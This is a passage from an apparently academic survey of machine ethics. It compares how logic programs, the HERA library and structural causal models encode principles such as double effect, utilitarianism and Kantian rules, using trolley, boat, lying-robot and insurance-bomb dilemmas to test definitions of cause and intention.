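The missing middle also means that a sugar pill that left all 100 patients unchanged would score 100, more than any of the three treatments. Giving the patients nothing would score 0, because no event involving them would take place. If there are two rights, life with a weight of 10 and property with a weight of 1, stealing from someone scores 10 − 1 = 9, because the thief gets credit for not killing the victim. This credit does little harm when a rule compares acts that affect the same people, as act utilitarianism does here, but it can lead to wrong verdicts under any rule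 that depends on whether a total is above or below zero.

### Eight principles

Berreby and colleagues encode eight principles in the model of the Right. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers and sorted them under twelve ethical principles. The 2017 framework appears under five of the twelve, more than any other applied framework in their review. Each of its eight rules states what makes an act impermissible:

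1. *No purely harmful acts*: the act has a bad consequence and no good one.
2. *Least bad consequence*: its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of some other available act.
3. *Benefits over costs*: its total is below zero.
4. *Act utilitarianism*: another available act has a higher total.
5. *Rule utilitarianism*: it falls under a general rule, and the acts under that rule have a combined total below zero.
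6. *Code of conduct*: it causes something that the code prohibits, in this case killing.
7. *Kantian rule*: it causes an event that involves people and is not one of the act's aims.
8. *Double effect*: it is bad in itself, or it causes a bad event that leads to a good one, or its total is below zero.

With the names spelled out and the references to time removed, four of the rules look like this:

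```
impermissible(act_utilitarian, A) :- total(A, N), total(B, M), N < M.
impermissible(conduct, A) :- leads_to(A, killing).
impermissible(kant, A) :- leads_to(A, E), involves_people(E), not aim(A, E).
impermissible(double_effect, A) :- leads_to(A, E), bad(E), leads_to(E, F), good(F).
```

The last line covers only the middle part of double effect. The other two parts have separate rules. An act is permissible under a principle if the program does not derive that it is impermissible. The eight principles permit the following treatments.

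| Principle | Permitted if the Good is helpfulness | Permitted if the Good is the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | all three | all three |
| Least bad consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits over costs | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all three | all three |
| Code of conduct | none | none |
| Kantian rule | none | none |
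| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Some of these verdicts depend more on details of the encoding than on the philosophy behind it. Least bad consequence favours Alpha because the program treats all the deaths under a treatment as one event, scored −20 for Alpha, −25 for Beta and −30 for Gamma. If each death were a separate event, the worst consequence of every treatment would be a single death, and all three would pass. With the French version's groups of five, the three treatments would tie at −5 under the 2017 rule.

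Rule utilitarianism permits Alpha, which kills more people than it cures, because the doctor has classed all three treatments as "uncertain cures". Their total helpfulness is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20. If Alpha were in a class of its own, the same principle would forbid it. Rule utilitarians ask what would happen if most people followed a rule such as "do not steal", whereas the program only adds up the values of the acts it is given, counting each once.

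The Kantian rule does worst. The doctor aims only to cure, so the deaths are unaimed effects on people, which is enough to forbid all three treatments. But the rule also counts a patient staying ill as an unaimed effect. It would therefore forbid a drug that cured 99 patients and left one as ill as before, although nobody has used that patient as a means to anything. It would also permit a poisoning if the poisoner aimed at the death of everyone the poison affected, because there would be no unaimed effects. The rule tests whether every effect on people was a goal, rather than whether the agent treats people merely as means, which was Kant's question. The causal model already includes part of what a better rule would need, because it links deaths to cures under Gamma but not under the other two treatments.

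Double effect does use that link. Gamma's deaths lead to 30 of its cures, so the program forbids Gamma, and another thousand direct cures would not change the verdict. Beta passes because its deaths lead to no further good and its total under helpfulness is 5. Alpha fails under helpfulness with a total of −5 but passes under the right to life, where the program credits it for the 65 patients it did nothing for. A defender of double effect would hardly accept that credit as a proportionately grave reason for 20 deaths.

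As in their trolley program, Berreby and colleagues treat a harm used as a means as an intended one, so a single rule covers Mangan's second and third conditions. But the rule checks only whether a bad event led to a good one. If one of the 25 people who die under Beta carried a donor card and their kidney saved a stranger, the program would forbid Beta, even though the doctor neither planned nor needed the donation.

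The published code also contains a misprint. The part of double effect that checks the total refers to a principle called `benefitsCosts`, but the rule for that principle is named `benCosts`. In answer set programming, a name that no rule defines never holds, so the code as printed would skip the check and permit Alpha under helpfulness. The published results list Alpha as impermissible, so the program that Berreby and colleagues ran presumably had the right name. Still, when a program permits whatever it cannot show to be forbidden, a spelling mistake can disable a moral rule without any sign of an error.

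### When the principles disagree

No treatment passes all eight tests, because two of them reject every treatment. If the doctor drops those two, Alpha passes the other six under the right to life. Under helpfulness, no treatment passes all six, because only Alpha has the least bad consequence and its harms outweigh its benefits. Berreby and colleagues describe the framework as a way of assessing acts, and leave open what an agent should do with the assessment. SCAI's *Merging action models to non-monotonic and deontic logics*, an outline for a doctoral project at the Sorbonne, makes the broader criticism that earlier work with causal models or action languages does "not really deal with ethical conflicts".

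Using fewer principles would not avoid the problem. In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier apply only three to the case of the man on the bridge. Their consequentialist test accepts pushing him and rejects doing nothing, and their deontological test does the reverse. Double effect rejects both options, since pushing uses the man's death as a means and standing by sacrifices five lives for one. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that an agent should consult as many frameworks as possible, perhaps combining their judgements by a vote.

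A simple way to choose among the three treatments is to give each one a vote for every one of the eight principles that permits it. Under helpfulness, Alpha gets 3 votes and Beta and Gamma get 4 each. Under the right to life, Alpha gets 6, Beta 4 and Gamma 3. But the principles are not independent. Double effect includes the benefits-over-costs test, so a treatment with a negative total loses two votes for one fault, and anybody who adds a near copy of an existing principle can change the winner. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful scheme by Ecoffet and Lehman, in which each theory has a limited budget of votes and a weight for how strongly the designers believe it. Near copies would matter less if they shared one weight, but somebody would still have to set the weights.

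Ranking the principles is simpler. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) let an agent put its principles in order of preference and use the lower ones to break ties. In their example, an old challenge to Kant, a killer comes to the door and asks where the agent's friend is hiding. The agent ranks double effect first, then a rule against doing anything forbidden, then a rule that allows any act supported by at least one moral rule or desire. Telling the truth and refusing to answer both satisfy double effect in their table, but only refusing satisfies the second principle, so the agent refuses. The example doesn't test the ranking much, because refusing satisfies all three principles and would be chosen in any order.

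Their other example, a program for Robin Hood, is a better test. Robin ranks a principle that favours moral acts above one that favours desired acts, so he gives money to Paul, the only poor man in the story. If the two principles were swapped, he would rob a rich man or court Marian instead.

For the doctor, ranking double effect first and act utilitarianism second gives Beta under helpfulness and Alpha under the right to life. Reversing the order gives Gamma under helpfulness and still gives Alpha under the right to life. A ranking settles the conflict between principles of the Right but not the earlier choice of what counts as good. It works best where the order is uncontroversial. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a system for aircraft by Dennis and colleagues, which ranks avoiding harm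 to people first, followed by avoiding harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property.

Treating some principles as limits and maximising within them is closely related to ranking principles. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) studies agents that may abandon an assigned task for moral reasons, including some that combine duties with utilitarian reasoning. Agents built on the same two theories behaved quite differently depending on whether they also tried to keep their commitment to the original task. Strict limits may rule out every option the doctor has. A limit of "do not kill" excludes all three treatments, and the 2017 program does not include the option of giving no treatment.

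Kolker and colleagues allow theories to tie in the ranking, and break ties by considering how each choice would look in hindsight. In their example, Hal has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. Stealing has the higher expected utility, even though Carla may then die for lack of insulin, but it is certain to break the law. Their procedure counts an objection to a choice when, according to some theory, another choice would have led to a better outcome and Hal could have foreseen this. It then picks the choice with the lowest expected number of objections. If utility and the law rank equally and Hal must either steal at once or wait the full two hours, waiting scores 0.84 and stealing at least 1, so he should wait. The procedure ignores how serious each objection is, so an unlawful entry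 counts as much as a death. A user who finds that absurd has to rank one theory above the other.

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, object to any such adding up. They follow the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, for whom an act is permissible if one can justify it to everyone it affects, using principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Their program compares one person's reasons with another's and ignores how many people share them. On this view it would not matter that Gamma kills 30 people and Alpha 20. The doctor would have to ask whether a patient's objection to being killed outweighs another patient's claim to be cured, and the answer might well rule out all three treatments. The drawback is that the doctor can't use the number of deaths to choose between two treatments that raise the same objection.

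In weighted argumentation, which dates back to at least 2011, each attack of one argument on another has a numerical strength. Baldi and colleagues extended the method to arguments that rest on explicit assumptions. Their version is meant to show what each way of resolving a conflict would sacrifice, and it leaves the final decision to a person. In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a seriously ill patient, who refuses it. The case involves two principles, respect for autonomy and beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being. The program treats both as assumptions that an argument can attack. Beneficence and the medical risk support giving the medicine, while autonomy and the refusal support withholding it. Each conclusion attacks the principle that supports the other. Without weights, the solver returns two consistent positions, one for each principle. If the patient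 agrees to take the medicine, it returns a single position that keeps both principles.

Baldi and colleagues then weight the facts but deliberately not the principles. The risk gets 7 out of 10 and the strength of the refusal gets 9. An argument is only as strong as its weakest fact, so each attack has a strength of 7, the smaller of the two numbers. The user sets a budget for how much inconsistency to tolerate. With a budget of 7, the program may ignore both attacks, which adds a third position that keeps both principles. This position supports giving the medicine with a strength of 7 and withholding it with a strength of 9. A robot cannot do both, but comparing the strengths gives a slight recommendation to withhold, which a human operator can override.

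This makes the conflict easier to inspect than a single total would, but it still requires weighing the principles. Comparing a 7 for medical risk with a 9 for reluctance assumes that the two scales match, and whoever designs the scales decides how much refusal it takes to outweigh a given danger. Where a fact is entered matters just as much. In the example, Baldi and colleagues count the patient's reduced mental capacity towards the risk but leave the refusal at 9. A doctor might think that reduced capacity makes a refusal less binding, and lowering that 9 to a 6 would reverse the recommendation.

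## Working out consequences with structural equations

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that finds an act's consequences by solving equations, whereas the event-calculus programs follow events from one moment to the next. Lindner and colleagues presented it in 2017 along with IMMANUEL, a robot that uses the library to judge moral dilemmas and explain its verdicts to people. HERA applies several moral principles to the same description of a situation. Its designers reason that an act that several principles permit may be acceptable to more people, and that when the principles give different verdicts, a robot can hesitate or ask a person what is right.

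### What goes into a model

HERA represents a situation as a causal agency model, which is a structural causal model with extra parts that moral principles need. The model is written (*A*, *C*, *F*, *I*, *u*, *W*). For the switch case, its parts are as follows, with the variable names spelled out.

| Part | Contents | In the switch case |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | actions | `throw`, `refrain` |
| *C* | consequences | `one_dies`, `five_die` |
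| *F* | an equation for each consequence | `one_dies := throw` and `five_die := ¬throw` |
| *I* | what the agent intends by each action | by throwing: `throw` and `¬five_die` |
| *u* | utilities | `one_dies` −1, `five_die` −5, `¬one_dies` 1, `¬five_die` 5 |
| *W* | the agent's options | throw the switch, or refrain |

Every variable is either true or false. Each option makes exactly one action true, and the program then works out the consequences in order, beginning with those that depend only on actions. A model cannot contain loops, so this always produces a single answer. The modeller supplies the intentions, but an agent always intends the action itself, cannot intend both a thing and its opposite, and can intend a consequence only if the action influences it.

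HERA decides what caused what by the but-for test. Write *M, w ⊨ φ* for "φ is true in model *M* when the agent takes option *w*", and *M[¬y]* for the model after an intervention that makes *y* false. Then *y* is a but-for cause of φ, written *y ⇝ φ*, if and only if

*M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ* and *M[¬y], w ⊨ ¬φ*

*y* causes φ if both are true and φ would have been false had *y* been false. When the bystander throws the switch, `one_dies` is true. Making `throw` false makes `one_dies` false too, so throwing the switch caused the death. By the same test, it also caused `¬five_die`, the survival of the five.

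In the worked examples, an intervention changes one variable and the others are recalculated from their equations, as in any structural model. Read literally, however, the 2017 definition of an intervention keeps every other variable at its old value, so no variable could ever cause a change in another.

### Three principles as formulas

The utilitarian principle compares totals. Let *cons(w)* contain every consequence that is true in option *w* and the negation of every consequence that is false. Option *w* is permissible if, for each available option *v*,

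*u(cons(w)) ≥ u(cons(v))*

where the utility of a set is the sum of its members' utilities.

The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, forbids an option only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Write *good(w)* for the members of *cons(w)* with positive utility and *bad(w)* for those with negative utility. Option *v* dominates option *w* if

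*good(w) ⊆ good(v)* and *bad(v) ⊆ bad(w)*

and at least one of these sets differs between the two options. So *v* keeps everything good about *w*, adds nothing bad and improves on it somewhere. An option is permissible if no other option dominates it. The test uses only the sign of each utility and ignores its size.

Under double effect, an action *a* must meet five conditions. The set *caused(a)* contains every consequence that *a* causes by the but-for test, and *c* and *d* stand for consequences in that set.

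| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| *u(a) ≥ 0* | The action itself is good or indifferent. |
| *I(c) → u(c) ≥ 0*, for every *c* | The agent intends nothing bad. |
| *I(c) ∧ u(c) > 0*, for some *c* | The agent intends something good. |
| *¬(c ⇝ d ∧ u(c) < 0 ∧ u(d) > 0)*, for every *c* and *d* | Nothing bad is a means to something good. |
| *u(caused(a)) > 0* | What the action causes is good on balance. |

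### A switch, a boat and a lie

Lindner and colleagues apply these principles to the switch case and two other dilemmas. In one of them, a boat is about to sink because it is overloaded. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he will die and the other three people aboard will survive. If they don't, all four will drown. With ∨ for "or", the equations are:

```
ship_sinks := ¬throw_man
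man_dies   := throw_man ∨ ship_sinks
three_die  := ship_sinks
```

The man's death has a utility of −1 and his survival 1, while the deaths of the three have a utility of −3 and their survival 3. The crew intend to save the three.

The last dilemma concerns a care robot that is supposed to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise and eat healthily. He is very unmotivated, so the robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. This is a lie, but it works:

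```
false_belief := lie
motivated    := false_belief
exercises    := motivated
healthy      := exercises
```

The false belief has a utility of −1, being healthy 5 and being unhealthy −5. The robot intends only that Mr Smith should be healthy. The three principles give these verdicts:

| Principle | Throw the switch | Leave it | Throw the man overboard | Keep him aboard | Lie | Don't lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
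| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | permitted | no verdict | permitted | no verdict | forbidden | no verdict |

The utilitarian row follows from the totals. Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4, and leaving it scores 1 − 5 = −4. In the boat case, throwing the man overboard scores 2 and keeping him scores −4. Lying scores 4, and not lying scores −5 if the absence of a false belief counts as neutral.

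The Pareto principle differs from the utilitarian one whenever the option with the better overall outcome is worse for someone or something. Throwing the switch is worse for the person on the side track, so it doesn't dominate leaving the switch alone, and both are permissible. Both would still be permissible if five thousand people stood on the main track. Lying likewise doesn't dominate honesty, because it causes a false belief that honesty avoids. On the boat, the man dies whatever the crew do, so throwing him overboard makes nobody worse off. It also saves three people, so it dominates keeping him aboard.

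Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which people rated dilemmas as morally difficult exactly when the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed. If that holds generally, people should find the boat dilemma easier than the switch dilemma. The finding also suggests a use for the Pareto principle, which permits too much to be a guide on its own, since a robot could consult somebody when the two principles disagree.

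Double effect forbids the lie because the false belief, which is bad, is a means to Mr Smith's health, which is good. If we make `false_belief` false and leave everything else in place, he has no motivation, does no exercise and is not healthy, so the false belief is a but-for cause of his health. Raising the utility of health to 5,000 would not change the verdict, because the formula uses only the signs of the utilities. The lie meets the other four conditions. A modeller who thinks that lying is wrong in itself can instead give the action a utility of −1, and it then fails the first condition.

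In the switch case, nothing good depends on the death. Making `one_dies` false while the switch stays thrown leaves the five alive. The balance of consequences is −1 + 5 = 4, but only if the survival of the five counts as a consequence of the action. The 2017 paper defines direct consequences as variables, not negated variables. Taken strictly, this definition leaves only the death, with a total of −1, and the principle would forbid throwing the switch. The published verdict therefore requires counting survival as a consequence and giving it a positive utility. If survival had a utility of zero, as the mere avoidance of something bad, the agent would intend nothing good.

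The boat verdict looks surprising because the crew kill someone to save others. Lindner and colleagues explain it with the but-for test, under which throwing the man overboard does not count as causing his death because he would have died anyway. (Whether the test is right about deaths with two sufficient causes is a separate problem.) The verdict would be the same even if the death counted as caused. The death would not be a means, because `man_dies` appears in no other equation. The boat floats because the man is no longer in it, and the three would be just as safe if he could swim ashore. The total would also still be positive, at −1 + 3 = 2.

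The push from the bridge isn't among the three dilemmas, but it shows the difference. A modeller could write:

```
man_dies := push
five_die := ¬man_dies
```

Setting `man_dies` to false now results in the deaths of the five, so the man's death is a means of saving them and double effect forbids the push. This model represents the collision and the death as one variable. If they were separate variables, as in the boat example, the principle would permit the push.

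The table has no verdict on refraining under double effect, on the ground that refraining has no direct consequences for the principle to assess. But Lindner and colleagues call refraining permissible when they discuss the switch and the lie. The formulas would forbid it, because it has no good intended consequence and its total is zero rather than positive. A robot that applied the formulas without an exemption would classify both lying and not lying as forbidden.

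### What the equations make easy

The event-calculus program of 2015 needed separate rules for prevention. HERA treats a death that did not happen as a negated variable and applies the same but-for test to it as to anything else. This also avoids the mistake that the 2015 rules made when a sixth person stood on the main track in front of the five. As equations, the case is:

```
sixth_dies := ¬throw
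five_die   := ¬throw ∧ ¬sixth_dies
```

Suppose the bystander throws the switch. To test whether this saved the five, we set `throw` to false and solve the equations again. The sixth person dies, which stops the train, so the five still survive. The test therefore gives the correct result that throwing the switch did not save them.

Sarmiento and colleagues, who prefer to trace events, count HERA among the few systems in machine ethics that have any mechanism for establishing causal relationships, but they object to its but-for test.

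The models are also short, with two equations for the switch case, where the event description needs far more rules. But `one_dies := throw` links a lever directly to a death, much like the shortcut of listing a death among the effects of pulling a lever. HERA avoids the worst result of that shortcut because it scores the action separately from its consequences, and so does not treat pulling a lever as bad in itself. Still, no train appears in the model. The modeller has to work out in advance where it will go and whom it will hit, and write new equations for a new track layout. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, praises HERA's flexibility but similarly objects that a person has to build each causal model and that the agent cannot revise it in a new environment.

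HERA is flexible because it keeps principles separate from models. Each principle is a formula, and a program called a model checker tests whether the formula is true of a given option. Adding a principle therefore requires changing existing models only if it needs information they lack. Slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* course list seven principles in the library, which exists in Python and Prolog. They include rules that judge only the action or only the intention, and bans on causing harm and on using harm as a means. There is also a Kantian rule, from *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2018), which needs a different kind of model that records whom an act affects. Other parts of the project deal with uncertain values and with plans of several actions.

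HERA is also simple enough that others have rebuilt it. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes Juno, a version that adds variables for background facts. In one of its equations, people can see when either it is daytime or the lights are on. Daylight is neither an action nor a consequence of one, so it did not fit naturally into the 2017 format.

Because a verdict is the truth or falsity of a formula, the program can use the formula to explain the verdict. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* applies the do-no-harm principle, which forbids an action that causes anything bad, to a trolley case with one person on each track. The program looks for sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of facts that guarantee the verdict, and necessary reasons, which are minimal conditions without which the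 verdict would have been different. The best explanations are both sufficient and necessary. For pulling the lever, the program finds that the death of the person on the side track is bad and that pulling the lever causes it. Either fact can serve as a short explanation.

The method cannot always find a necessary reason that is part of a sufficient one. If pulling the lever kills two people, for example, each death is enough to forbid it, so removing one would not change the verdict. The method is also slow, because the number of combinations it must search can grow exponentially. For double effect, explaining the same small trolley case took several minutes on a desktop computer.

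### Changes and omissions

Berreby and colleagues grant that structural models handle counterfactuals well, but object that they cannot distinguish conditions from changes, or actions from omissions, and that judgements of responsibility depend on both distinctions. They take this objection from *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus* (Hopkins and Pearl, 2007). The concession is notable because Judea Pearl developed the structural framework.

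Hopkins and Pearl compare two stories. In one, a man blows out a candle that has only five minutes of wax left, and an hour later the room is dark. In the other, a man sets an alarm clock. His wife would have set it for the same time, but she sees that he already has, and the alarm rings in the morning.

```
wax_runs_out := ¬blow
dark         := blow ∨ wax_runs_out

wife_sets    := ¬man_sets
rings        := man_sets ∨ wife_sets
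```

The two pairs of equations differ only in names. Yet according to Hopkins and Pearl, most people would say that the man caused the alarm to ring but not that he caused the room to be dark an hour later. Any definition of cause based only on the equations must treat the stories alike. The man is the cause in both under Halpern and Pearl's definition, and in neither under HERA's but-for test. Hopkins and Pearl attribute the difference in people's judgements to the kind of outcome, since darkness is a lasting condition while the ringing of an alarm is a change.

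In their example of an omission, two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. A bystander could have jumped in front of one of the bullets but did not.

```
dies := (no_rescue ∧ shot_1) ∨ shot_2
```

We would call the first assassin's shot a cause of the death, but we would hardly say that of the bystander's failure to jump. In the equation, however, `no_rescue` and `shot_1` are interchangeable.

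Hopkins and Pearl respond by rebuilding structural models inside the situation calculus. Fluents represent lasting conditions and actions represent changes. The modeller also supplies an ordered list of actions, and the program carries out each one if its preconditions hold. To test a counterfactual, the modeller deletes an action from the list or forces it to occur regardless of its preconditions. In their main example, a captain gives a signal, two riflemen shoot and a prisoner dies. Suppose the captain had given no signal but the second rifleman had shot anyway. The modeller deletes the signal and forces the second rifleman's shot. The program skips the first rifleman's shot because he has seen no signal, and the prisoner still dies.

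Under this approach, the event of the candle flame being blown out depends on the man, but the condition of the room being dark an hour later does not, because the wax would run out even if he didn't blow. Hopkins and Pearl do not define what it means for one event to cause another, and leave that as the next step. Batusov (2019), in *Logical Foundations for AC*, lists this among the approach's problems and also questions the forcing of actions whose preconditions fail.

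Ordinary equations can separate the questions too, if they mention time:

```
dark_now        := blow
wax_runs_out    := ¬blow
dark_in_an_hour := dark_now ∨ wax_runs_out
```

Blowing now causes `dark_now` but not `dark_in_an_hour` under the but-for test, which is the correct result. A change is a difference between the values at two moments. The alarm starts ringing at the set time, whereas the darkness after an hour only continues, and a definition of cause could use that difference. The man still does not count as a cause of the ringing under the but-for test, but that is a fault of the test, which fails whenever there is a back-up cause.

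Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, turn this trick into a general method. They calculate each variable's value from the values one step earlier, so a model takes in a history of outside influences and produces a history of results. An intervention is defined by when it happens as well as what it sets. If a drug works only when taken on two consecutive days, for example, moving one dose by a day can decide whether the patient recovers. Loops are no longer a problem, because a variable may depend on its own earlier value.

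One of their examples also shows that properties do not persist by default in structural equations, as they do in the event calculus. A bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws a rock at it, so the equation is `shattered := suzy_throws ∨ billy_throws`. Suzy throws at step 2 and Billy at step 4. The calculation makes `shattered` true at step 3, false at step 4 and true again at step 5, although nothing has repaired the bottle. Adding `shattered` to the right-hand side makes the damage last. But the modeller has to add such a term for every lasting property, whereas in the event calculus a single law of inertia covers them all. Berreby and colleagues are therefore wrong that structural models cannot represent change. HERA could even use the candle equations above unchanged.

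HERA represents omissions with the variable `refrain`, which appears in none of the equations in the switch case. When the bystander refrains, the five die. To test whether refraining caused this, the program sets `refrain` to false and leaves `throw` false. The five still die, so refraining was not the cause. Lindner and Möllney state as a general rule that refraining never causes anything, and say that this lets the models distinguish causing harm from letting it happen. The do-no-harm principle therefore forbids throwing the switch and permits leaving it alone. It would also permit an agent to let a weapon go off when one press of a lever would have stopped it.

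This draws the distinction, but the intervention describes an impossible case in which the bystander neither throws the switch nor refrains. The result also depends on how the modeller writes one equation. Exactly one of the two actions is true in each option, so `five_die := refrain` gives the same deaths as `five_die := ¬throw`. With `refrain` in the equation, however, refraining causes five deaths, so the do-no-harm principle forbids it. Throwing the switch no longer counts as saving anyone, because making `throw` false while `refrain` stays false leaves the five alive. Its only remaining consequence is the death on the side track, so double effect forbids it. The utilitarian and Pareto verdicts stay the same.

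A weaker form of this part of the objection holds. Structural models can label something an omission, but they cannot derive that label from the rest of the model. The 2018 event-calculus program, by contrast, derives omissions from the preconditions of actions. Unlike HERA, it counts leaving the switch alone as a cause of the five deaths. Both systems' designers had to stipulate what omissions bring about, but those of the event-calculus program built the rule into the program, so it applies to every story. If the switch is locked in the event description, the bystander cannot throw it and so omits nothing. In HERA, the modeller has to remove `throw` from the list of options, and the bystander still "refrains" even though they can do nothing.

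## Telling an intended harm from a side effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. The options and results are the same for both cars, yet the doctrine of double effect permits only the first car's choice, because the second car intends the dog's death. They use the example to show that applying the doctrine takes more than a list of outcomes. Kant's rule against using people merely as means also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Researchers disagree about what information a program needs besides the outcomes.

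Berreby and colleagues treat any harm that serves as a means as intended, without adding anything about the agent's mind. This is enough to forbid pushing the man off the bridge. But their rule does not distinguish between the two cars, because the dog's death is not a means in either case. The person survives because the car turns, and would survive even if the dog jumped out of the way.

In HERA, the modeller lists what the agent intends. The second car's list would include the dog's death, so the rule against intending anything bad would forbid the car's choice. In the push case, that rule forbids the push only if the modeller adds the man's death to the list, but HERA forbids it anyway because it separately tests whether a harm is a means to the goal.

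A list of aims can also mislead when the agent is mistaken about the facts. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and his driving killed him, so a program that only compared aims with consequences would wrongly report an intentional killing. Louis did not know who the pedestrian was and did not want to hit anyone on the way.

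In their 2007 program, Pereira and Saptawijaya labelled each killing by hand. They later replaced the labels with a counterfactual test of whether the good outcome would have been lost if the harm had not happened. *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* implements this test with a logic program modelled on Pearl's structural approach. The program finds background facts that explain what happened, changes the fact in question and derives what would have followed. By this test, hitting the man from the bridge is a means of saving the five, but hitting the person on the side track is not.

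The same question gives plausible answers for the loop track. Hitting the man there is a means if only his body stops the train, and a side effect if a heavy object behind him would have stopped it anyway. But the answer depends on which fact the program changes. If the man on the bridge had been hit but survived, the train would still have stopped, so a person who pushes him could claim to need only the collision, not the death.

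### Would the agent still act?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) derives an agent's intentions from the agent's preferences instead of asking the modeller to list them. An agent intends an outcome if the agent would have no reason to act were that outcome already guaranteed. Someone who waters a plant intends it to grow, because they would not water it if it were certain to grow anyway.

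The definition uses a structural causal model together with the agent's utilities. Let *a* be the chosen act, *a′* an alternative and *O* a set of outcome variables. When there is no uncertainty, the agent intends to affect *O* if

*u(a) ≤ u(a′, with O fixed at the values it has under a)*

and no smaller set than *O* would satisfy this. With uncertainty, expected utilities replace the utilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply the definition to the loop track, using separate variables for the train hitting the man, his death and the train stopping. The push has the same structure:

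```
man_hit    := push
man_dies   := man_hit
five_saved := man_hit
```

Suppose the bystander cares only about minimizing deaths. Pushing leads to one death. The table shows how many people would die if the bystander did not push but one of the outcomes happened anyway.

| Outcome guaranteed | Deaths without pushing | As good as pushing? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five are saved | 0 | yes | yes |
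| The man is hit | 1 | yes | yes |
| The man dies | 6 | no | no |

So the bystander intends the train to hit the man but does not intend to kill him. If the modeller merges the collision and the death into one variable, guaranteeing the death also saves the five, and the bystander does intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend the merged version when the agent cannot imagine the collision without the death. They accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, a weakness that HERA's test for means shares.

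The definition refers to sets because people often have several reasons for one act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, he would plant the bomb even if it could not hurt Sibella, so he does not intend her death. If he wants both dead and either death would be reason enough, he would still plant the bomb if just one of the deaths were guaranteed to happen without it. He would not plant it if both were guaranteed, so the definition counts both deaths as intended.

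The modeller also chooses which alternatives to compare with the act. In another example, an agent can save George, save Tom and Jim at the cost of a pair of new shoes, or do nothing. The agent values the shoes at slightly more than a life, so the utilities are 9, 8.5 and 0, and the agent saves George. Comparing this act with doing nothing shows only an intention to save George, while comparing it with saving Tom and Jim also shows an intention to protect the shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the socially approved act in the comparison, but this brings a moral judgement into the calculation of intention.

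Sometimes a variable that the agent meant to affect takes the wrong value, as when a surgeon operates to save a patient who then dies. To avoid calling that death intended, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) require an intended outcome to be the best of those the agent thought possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) show in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that this requirement gives the wrong result in other cases. In their example, a recommendation program earns a reward when a user keeps watching, and the reward is highest when the user falls asleep with the app running. The program cannot influence whether the user falls asleep. Yet under the 2018 definition, it counts as intending the user's watching only in the cases where the user does.

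Ward and colleagues fix this by tying an intention to an outcome in particular circumstances, and only where the agent's choice makes a difference. They prove that an agent who intentionally causes an outcome, by their definition, is an actual cause of it in the agent's own model of the world. This handles the case of Louis and his uncle, because in Louis's model the pedestrian is someone else. It does not help with the push, where the bystander's model is accurate and the death is still not among the bystander's reasons for pushing.

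### A bomb on a plane

English law has had to deal with people who excuse a harm they foresaw by saying they didn't intend it. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, uses the standard legal example of a plane's owner who puts a bomb on it to collect the insurance. The owner doesn't want to kill the passengers but knows that they will die. Ashton gives the payout a utility of 100 and the deaths some negative utility. The owner would not plant the bomb if the payout were guaranteed anyway, but would still plant it if only the deaths were. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, then, the owner does not intend to kill anyone.

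Courts can convict an owner who plants a bomb to collect insurance, even if the passengers' deaths are only a side effect. They can do so on what lawyers call oblique intent, which covers side effects that the defendant knew to be virtually certain. Ashton counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a threshold, either given the act or given that the agent gets the outcome they intended. The second condition covers a bomb that goes off only 1.5% of the time, because the passengers will probably live but are certain to have died if the owner collects the insurance.

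Extending the doctrine of double effect to prohibit obliquely intended harms would forbid too much, though Ashton does not propose this. A bystander who throws the switch knows that the person on the side track will die, so that death is obliquely intended too. The prohibition would remove the doctrine's central distinction between harms an agent intends and harms the agent only foresees.

Written as equations, the three cases look the same:

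| Case | Act | What it brings about | Good result | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | throw the switch | the train changes track | five live | one dies |
| Push | push the man | the train hits him | five live | one dies |
| Plane | plant the bomb | the plane explodes | insurance payout | passengers die |

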